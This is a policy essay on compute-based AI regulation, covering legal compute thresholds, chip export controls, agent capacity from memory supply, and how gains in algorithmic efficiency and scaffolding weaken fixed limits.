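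On these figures, Ord's model trained with 10²⁴ operations would generally perform like one trained with 10²⁶, not 10²⁷. That equals the American threshold and is ten times the European one. A plateau at a hundredfold means that a threshold of 10²⁵ can miss models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, but regulators can safely ignore smaller ones. The plateau is least reassuring about cyberattacks, which depend heavily on coding.

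The plateau has probably risen as well. The estimates come from a 2023 analysis, done before OpenAI and others released models trained specifically to reason at length. Ord cites a test on visual puzzles in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models were trained differently, and some of the improvement must have come from that.

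Thresholds remain somewhat useful because developers raise the plateau mostly by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and that compute counts under all three laws. A developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning moves closer to the threshold even if its pre-training runs stop growing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent safety audits, lists reinforcement learning and inference as factors that have grown in importance relative to pre-training.

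### Inference inside training

Developers can also use the extra inference before release, as part of training, which Ord thinks has mixed effects. In the simplest case, a developer runs a model with a lot of inference on many problems, keeps the best answers and trains the next model on them. This would relieve a shortage of good training data and let pre-training grow again. It would also make thresholds work better, since the EU counts the compute used to generate private training data.

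Repeating the cycle could have larger effects. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest a move without searching, but the program played better when it searched through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of this search, searched again with the improved network, and kept repeating the process. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated a world champion. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Nobody knew in 2025 whether language models could improve as much this way, and Ord listed several reasons why they might not.

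If they can, a company's best model could improve greatly before anyone outside learned of it. Ord worried that the AI Act requires oversight only once a model is deployed. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, partly address this concern, because under them developers are expected to give notice before or during training. But the guidelines concern models that a developer intends to put on the European market. *Beyond Training* cites legal work arguing that the Act also covers systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out what this requires at the inference stage. The laws in California and New York are clearer, because they require the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use.

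### Other ways to fall outside

Inference is the last of four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos examine. Reuse means training a model with the help of an existing one, for instance by distillation. Expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and training it further. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines and before California and New York settled their current texts, which deal with some of the gaps:

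| Technique | Estimated effect | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | General ability starts to rise at about 15% of the original compute | Counts | Counts |
| Reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Teacher's training doesn't count, but generating private data does | Not mentioned |
| Expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Smaller model's training counts | Probably counts as a "material modification" |
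| Extra inference | Replaces about 100 times the training compute, more in maths and coding | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

EU rules on fine-tuning are looser when a company other than the original developer does it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is about twice the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning.

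Reuse is the gap that lawmakers have most clearly chosen to leave open. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the rules should cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold. The Commission instead excluded the teacher's training, and New York dropped the clause that would have covered some distilled models. A practical argument for leaving the gap open is that a developer often can't know how much compute went into another company's model.

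### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes a more basic objection. She led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models and would have to comply with such rules. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concludes that thresholds as governments have designed them are shortsighted and likely to fail. She also notes that no model in use in 2024 met the US order's criteria, so the order addressed hypothetical future models rather than the harms of existing ones.

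The part of this criticism aimed at fixed thresholds has held up well. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to exceed the European threshold, named three more that were estimated to exceed it, and thought there might be a handful of others. At the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of leading models. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest models falls to a tenth of their compute within 20 months, and it covers more and more ordinary models. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach any given ability with less compute, so some capable models stay below the threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, along with other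 tests and clearer rules for counting operations.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure and propose using it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely and test for capabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It also argues that mistakes do little harm when the duty is light, such as registering a model.

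The defence is convincing for laws like California's. Publishing a safety plan is not a great burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so covering a harmless model does little damage. Missing a model also does less damage than it seems, because a regulator can identify the leading developers as long as each has at least one model above the threshold. The companies best able to run models with enormous amounts of inference have mostly trained very large ones too. The threshold is much worse at identifying every dangerous model, and it would miss a small group using a modest model intensively.

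### Possible repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count inference compute. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and raises the compute per request from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵. (They call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) The regulator would treat the extra inference as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which would put the model at 10²⁶, above the European threshold. They admit that hundreds of models are large enough for this to matter, and that regulators would struggle to monitor them all.

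Ord sees a deeper difficulty in counting inference, which is that the total depends on what each user does. A threshold on training separates models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't, but under a threshold that includes inference, the same model could be exempt or regulated depending on its use. A developer also couldn't report the total before training, as the EU now expects. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose training prepares them to benefit from heavy inference. This is easier to apply because the developer knows how it trained the model. But the leading companies have all adopted such training, so the lower threshold might soon be the only one that matters. At the end of 2024 it would have covered fewer than 40 organisations, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, a number a regulator could have managed.

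Testing capability directly gets closer to what regulators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Including systems means the definition covers the software and inference that make a model more capable. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and the result depends on how much inference the testers can afford. Because the definition is relative to the best models, a model able to help with a biological weapon would also drop out of the category once it was more than a year behind, although it would be no less dangerous. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" have the same problem, since the Commission doesn't tie them to a fixed level.

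Regulating companies by size avoids measuring models. California and New York don't really do this, because their revenue test applies on top of the compute test. A giant company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under either law, however much inference it sold. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would have only the lighter duties. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies might come to pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to legislate again. A test based on a company's total spending on compute, for both training and inference, would take account of inference without converting it into an equivalent amount of training compute. New York's original version came fairly close, but it counted only the cost of training.

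International agreements would rely far more heavily on thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set limit. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference in where they draw the line. One proposal adds a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. Two would also prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. A speed limit covers inference as well as training, because it applies whatever the chips are doing, but a state could get around it by running copies of a model on many smaller clusters. A treaty that bans training runs by size would also let compute thresholds directly settle high-stakes decisions, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against because compute is an even poorer guide to risk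 than capability is.

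## Whether running models at scale makes chips matter more

Training thresholds don't count the compute used for inference, but inference still requires chips. Several analysts of export controls are therefore more hopeful than Ord. They argue that if more of AI's value comes from running more copies of models for longer, a country's stock of chips limits how much of that value it can get, even after it has trained or copied an excellent model.

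### Each agent occupies hardware

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that rated compute against data and talent, made this argument late that year in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. A model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one keeps its chips busy ten times as long, so the same chips serve fewer people. A country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. Its developers then collect less data and earn less, so they can afford fewer chips for the next model. Heim added that a developer with ten times its competitor's compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI agents working for it.

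Those agents matter most if they do AI research. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, points out that automated research needs compute both to run the agents and to carry out the experiments they propose. He thinks a small lead could compound, because early discoveries would improve the agents that make later ones. That is possible, but nobody knows how soon extra agents would run out of experiments worth doing.

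The argument applies mainly to slowing a rival state, and it makes the policy broader. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said in the same interview that a limit on training could be aimed at particular military applications, whereas a limit on running models is more about productivity. Restricting inference holds back a rival's whole economy, so it is harder to defend as a narrow security measure.

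### From memory shipments to agents

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Epoch AI researchers Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They work out how many chips the memory could equip, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

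Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies figures for a worked example. Suppose memory makers ship a billion gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, holds about 20,700 gigabytes:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 20,700 ≈ 48,000 racks, or about 3.5 million chips

Customers had bought about that many racks of GB300s and slightly older GB200s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens those racks could write per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Dividing by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumed users would accept, gives the number of agents:

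| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 real test runs, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. The lower two rows represent agents, which carry long histories of files and earlier steps. The bottom row may be too pessimistic. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing 2026) reports that agents mostly reread text they have already seen, and that an operator that stores the results of the first reading can skip much of the work.

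Li and Bye applied their method to all the memory due to ship from 2025 to 2027. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, reports their result as 30 to 170 million agents running leading models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The estimate doesn't measure the quality of the work, and it leaves no chips for training.

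The number of agents a country can run depends heavily on the model it uses. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. A country with a tenth of the chips could therefore run 190 million DeepSeek agents, while a country with 72% of them could run at most 43 million Fable 5 agents. The country with more chips could also switch to DeepSeek and run seven times as many agents as the other, so more chips are still an advantage when both use the same model. But a rival with fewer chips can run more agents by using a weaker model, which works better for translating documents than for a research problem that none of its agents can solve.

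Inference capacity is growing faster than the usual measures of compute suggest. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that raw computing speed grew only 2.6 times over the same period. The capacity estimate uses an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Each unit of computing speed therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). Because newer hardware accounts for much of the improvement, a country cut off from new chips loses more agents than its lost computing speed would suggest.

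### Whether demand outruns supply

Withholding chips does the most damage when they are scarce everywhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models that produce those tokens.

Another way to estimate demand is to look at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both the text the models read and the text they wrote. If every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need models to write between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The newest chips could meet that demand for short tasks but might fall well short at the longest contexts. There were already signs of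 a shortage. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic later spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Li and Bye are less sure that the shortage will last. If only a fifth of the compute in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That is more than the roughly $1 trillion that leading developers' revenue would reach by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Current prices probably won't last, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% a quarter, according to research that Stewart summarises.

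Cheaper AI need not reduce demand for chips. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for them. In *AI efficiency fuels Jevons Paradox debate over HBM demand*, Fan (2026) reports that the memory industry could see the same effect as AI agents spread. The evidence so far supports the same pattern in AI, as token use has soared while prices have collapsed. A shortage today is therefore fairly well established, but a shortage in 2028 is much less so. If there were a glut, chip controls would weaken even if the law stayed the same, because operators with idle machines would have more reason to accept customers they should refuse.

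A ban also has little effect on a country that already has as many chips as it wants. Miller mentioned reports in late 2024, before agents became widespread, that renting AI chips cost less in China than in the United States, which suggested either weak demand or a smaller shortage than U.S. officials thought.

### What a limit on processing speed misses

US chip controls rely mainly on total processing performance, which measures arithmetic, but the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast chips can read memory. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that for each token, the chips must read the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of GB200s can read 576,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single user takes a tiny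 fraction of that time.

Operators get round this by serving many users together, so that the chips read the weights once for all of them. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when a rack serves more than about 870 users, each with 8,000 tokens of context. When chips read a prompt, however, they can process all of its tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed is the limit from the start. Somala estimates that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when they generate text, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

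Nvidia's H20 shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |

Somala reports that the H20 can generate about 20% more tokens per second at its peak than the H100. The H20 also has a shorter delay between tokens when it serves few users at once.

A limit on a whole data center has the same weakness if it counts only TPP. The threshold in section 744.24 is 12,000,000 TPP, which equals about 758 H100s with a combined bandwidth of roughly 2,500 terabytes per second. An operator using chips with the H20's proportions could have 5,067 of them at the same TPP, with about 20,000 terabytes per second, eight times the bandwidth of the H100s.

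Regulators can add a test for memory, as BIS did when it eased sales of the H200. The United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Heim thought the restriction would affect deploying models more than training them, although he did not think the government had given that as its reason.

A bandwidth test can go out of date too. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version of the text so far, which Somala says shrinks the KV cache by over 90%. The chip then has much less to read from memory, so arithmetic again becomes the main limit for short and medium-length tasks, and the H100 regains its advantage. BIS would have to keep revising its formula as developers change how their models work.

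### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia began selling the H20 in February 2024. Somala cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that it made over a million that year, most of them probably for China, and urged the United States to ban the chip quickly. Export controls take a year or two to have their full effect because buyers keep the chips they already own. He expected the delay to be longer for inference, since an old chip can run models long after it has become uncompetitive for training them.

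The US banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H20 sales that spring were $4.6 billion. In July the Trump administration said it would allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Heim's interview predates this dispute, but his reasoning helps explain the case for a ban. He did not expect controls to stop a Chinese developer from training a model that needed about 20,000 chips, since the developer could probably still find that many. He thought the shortage might instead appear when many people began to use the model. A chip that is poor for training but good for inference would relieve that shortage.

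Nvidia and the officials who favoured sales argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers would write software for Huawei's chips, and their purchases would fund better ones. Selling China a chip well below Nvidia's best, they argued, would keep those developers dependent on American technology and help fund American research.

The argument about dependence has some force, because software written for one company's chips is hard to move to another's. But the H20 was well below Nvidia's best chips mainly in arithmetic, so its low TPP was a poor reason to think it harmless. Selling H20s also uses up memory. Three H20s contain as much as one GB300, so the memory in a million H20s would fill about 333,000 GB300s, ignoring the newer chip's need for a newer type. While memory limits production, each sale to China leaves less for other buyers. The case against selling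 therefore seems stronger if the aim is to slow a rival. However, open sales leave better records than smuggling, which helps anyone trying to verify an agreement.

### Spreading inference out

The opposite view is that inference weakens chip controls, because it can use hardware that is useless for training a leading model. Much of the evidence comes from Somala, who wanted tighter controls. Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips in 2023, when dozens of them were trying to build their own models, and many then gave up. A researcher at Alibaba's cloud business said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were really separate groups in different places. Chips split up this way are bad for training, but each group can run its own copy of a finished model.

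Somala also estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. Chips from other designers, including Huawei, can also run inference. Speed may matter less in future, because an agent that works overnight can run on slower hardware. Stratechery distinguishes this "agentic inference", in which nobody is waiting, from "answer inference", in which a person is.

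The claim about older chips has not held up well. Somala based it on a trend in which arithmetic speed tripled every two years while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of only 1.6. But from the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4 and TPP by 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Nvidia's newer racks also let 72 chips share their memory, which suits very large models. Older chips can still run agents, but each agent costs more in hardware and electricity.

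Most alternatives to Nvidia's chips come from American companies that use TSMC's factories and the same three memory suppliers, so a buyer who switches to them still depends on the same chokepoints. Huawei is the main exception.

Commercial inference is staying at large sites. Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. Stratechery uses the deal to show that hardware built for training also works for inference. A regulator looking for large developers can easily find a contract of that size. However, Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and that some of it probably runs open-weight models for many smaller companies.

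### Small sites and hidden agents

A small site is much harder to find than a large training cluster. At the same power per chip as Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster, 700 H100s would draw about 0.9 megawatts, excluding cooling. SemiAnalysis runs its public tests of AI hardware on over 1,000 chips that use about 2 megawatts. An ordinary industrial building can hold that much equipment, and a satellite photograph would show nothing unusual. Internet traffic can reveal a service with many customers, but agents working on their owner's research might send and receive very little data.

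This matters most for keeping dangerous capability from small groups. In the worked example, 48,000 racks could run 14 million agents with very long contexts, or about 300 per rack. The four B200-generation racks that fit under the limit in section 744.24 could run about 1,200. A group planning a cyberattack may need only a few agents. A shortage that kept a country from running millions of agents would make such a group pay more, but would probably not stop it.

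For an agreement between states, the effect depends on what they agree to limit. If they ban only large training runs, inspectors can ignore scattered sites that run permitted models. If they also limit automated AI research, a small hidden stock of chips matters. One percent of the racks in the example could run about 140,000 long-context agents, and the owner could spread those racks across dozens of buildings. Searching for large data centers would not find them, so inspectors would have to account for chips from the factory onwards.

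## Getting the same capability from less compute

A stock of chips becomes more useful each year, even if its owner never adds to it. Developers find training methods that reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, and operators find ways to run trained models with less computation. Programmers also improve scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, which gets more out of the model without retraining it. Export controls can't stop people who learn of these improvements from applying them to chips they already own.

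### Measuring the savings in training

Researchers usually describe progress in training as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks each year. Epoch AI estimates this factor at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with Google DeepMind.

They first needed a scale that covers several years of models. A benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, which often takes only a year or two. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

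Score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Many models have scores on several benchmarks, so the fit can place old and new models on the same scale.

The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

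C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises when ln F rises by 1, where F is compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays the same if ln F falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold a year.

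The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone, the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 each year. Using Llama 3.1, it falls by a factor of 20, and the full range across the three families is 1 to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that surveys the literature, lists central estimates from 3 to 20, with error bars from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One common method is to find the model that reached a certain score with the least compute at each date and draw a line through the results. Published compute figures exist for so few models that this method has sometimes produced absurd answers, including a 30,000-fold reduction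 in compute per year.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled from stronger ones, to isolate the effect of better methods. Someone worried about the spread of a capability should include them, because latecomers will learn from models that already exist. This is a reason to use the higher estimates for latecomers and the lower ones for the leading developers.

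### Sixfold savings against a fixed limit

Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 10²⁵ operations today. If that requirement falls sixfold each year, it will be 36 times smaller in two years, or about 2.8 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run that needs about 3,200 H100s today would need about 90 in two years.

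The answer depends heavily on the yearly saving:

| Saving per year | Operations needed after two years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | about 3,200 |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 810 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 360 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | about 90 |
| 10 times | 10²³ | about 33 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 or 2 |

If each chip uses as much power as those in Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster, 3,200 H100s draw about 4 megawatts and 90 draw about 0.1 megawatts, excluding cooling. The 90-chip cluster is also far below the 758 H100s at which the new American rule on overseas data centers applies.

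That second model would fall far below a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after about 15 months a developer needs only a tenth of the compute to match a model trained at the threshold. The threshold still covers the leading companies, but it covers fewer and fewer of the other developers who can build models with the capabilities that first worried legislators.

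Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for treaties, because a treaty's cap is supposed to stop a capability from existing at all. The strictest proposed cap is 10²⁴ operations, which about 325 H100s can perform in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after two years a state training at the cap could match what took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations when it signed. Negotiators could lower the cap at the same pace to hold capability constant, but after two years it would be 2.8 × 10²² operations. Nine H100s can perform that many in 90 days, and a single server usually holds eight. This is why Barnett's version of a treaty also restricts research into better methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

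### Where the savings come from

Small developers might not get the full sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, yet the two are not very different in design.

Better data may account for a lot of the difference. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now pay for carefully filtered, purpose-made and machine-written material. The other explanation is that some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods experimentally with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The modern design needed about 6 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend holds up to 10²³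 operations, the saving exceeds 20,000 times. The move from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of algorithmic progress may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than chips improved over the same decade.

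If that is right, a group that stays small gains less from new methods than the headline figure implies. The same experiments suggest a saving of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ operations. Two years at that rate would reduce 10²⁵ operations to about 2 × 10²⁴, which takes 650 H100s running for 90 days, compared with 90 H100s at the sixfold rate. But no training run in the study exceeded 10¹⁸ operations, so the 2.2 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after pre-training, and better data may help small models as much as large ones. The sixfold figure is a reasonable middle estimate for planning, but a regulator who relies on it should expect it to be several times too high or too low.

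### Cheaper answers

Running models has become cheaper too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's price by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged per token, and kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

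Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, neither of which means that a task needs less computation. To separate the causes, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps profits low. After they adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about a factor of 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is the relevant figure for chip controls, and at that rate an operator with a fixed set of chips could run nine times as many agents of the same ability after two years.

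Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score fell even faster, by a factor of 13 a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, and this slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. A new and dangerous capability would therefore be expensive to use for only a short time.

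But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price only about halves each year. The price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold each year.

These results are compatible because they describe different customers. A small group planning one harmful task can use the cheapest model able to do it, so it benefits from the steep falls in cost. A country that wants its companies to use the best models available faces rising costs, and a shortage of chips still hurts it.

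The compute needed for a given capability may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that a model below some size probably can't be a good general agent, however its developer trains it. Small distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so benchmarks may overstate how much the compute needed has fallen.

### More from the same model

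The effect of scaffolding is harder to express in terms of compute, because experiments measure it in test scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, one of the more careful comparisons, Starace (2026) gave five models the same 139 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. No model can do these tasks without some kind of scaffold, so his baseline was the plainest one available, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. One alternative made the model write a full plan first. The other split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

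On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points less accurate with the plain loop than with its best scaffold. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault may have spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also used a different browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, which could explain some of the difference. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a model that already plans before it answers might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

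METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no gain from replacing METR's simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a set of software repairs when it moved from a public scaffold to xAI's own.

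A good scaffold seems to improve greatly on a badly suited one, but a second good scaffold adds little. If so, a group gets one large gain from scaffolding, whereas training methods have improved year after year. A rough 2023 calculation, listed in Epoch AI's survey, estimated that individual improvements made after training were each equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. At the low end, one such improvement would bring a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations to the level of one trained with 10²⁵.

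Chip controls barely affect this step. A scaffold is a small piece of software that anyone can copy, and a more complex scaffold doesn't necessarily use more inference than a simpler one. In Starace's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheapest and most accurate on the harder questions when it planned first and then carried out the plan.

### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives the main reply to the view that control of compute must therefore fade. It distinguishes relative from absolute capability. Cheaper training has an access effect, because more people can afford existing capabilities, and a performance effect, because everyone, including those with the most compute, gets more from what they have.

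If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a small group that can use 10²³ operations to train a model will, after two years, be able to build what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the start. A leading developer that can use 10²⁶ will be able to build what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷, so it will still be a thousand times ahead. In practice the gap widens, because leading developers keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years of that growth would put the developer 25,000 times ahead of a group still using 10²³ operations.

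An embargo on chips can still slow a rival when AI methods become more efficient for everyone. If it leaves China with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, shared efficiency gains don't make up that tenfold difference. The main exception is when the gains spread unevenly. A country short of chips has more reason to look for savings, and if it finds some that its rivals don't copy, it closes part of the gap. Rivals usually copy methods once they are public.

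Controlling compute can at most delay small groups. Suppose a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability at 10²⁵ operations, and a group has enough compute for 10²². If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, defenders have a little under four years before the group can train such a model itself. They have more than six years if it falls threefold each year, and three years if it falls tenfold. Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted governments to use this time to prepare defences, and to have the largest developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. Early warning from large training runs is therefore valuable even if controlling small ones is hopeless. These estimates assume that the group has to train its own model, and the delay could be far shorter if somebody publishes the weights of the developer's model.

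### Finding better methods also takes chips

Control of compute might slow efficiency gains, because researchers need chips to discover what works. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ operations and cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the small scale would not know how much it saves at the large one. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has also described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

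A developer cut off from chips can therefore run fewer experiments and will probably find fewer improvements. A treaty that capped training runs would slow the discovery of methods that only help above the cap, so the calculation that its limit would weaken by a factor of 36 in two years may be too pessimistic. But slowing discovery doesn't stop developers from using methods that others have already found, and Chinese and American developers can read each other's papers.

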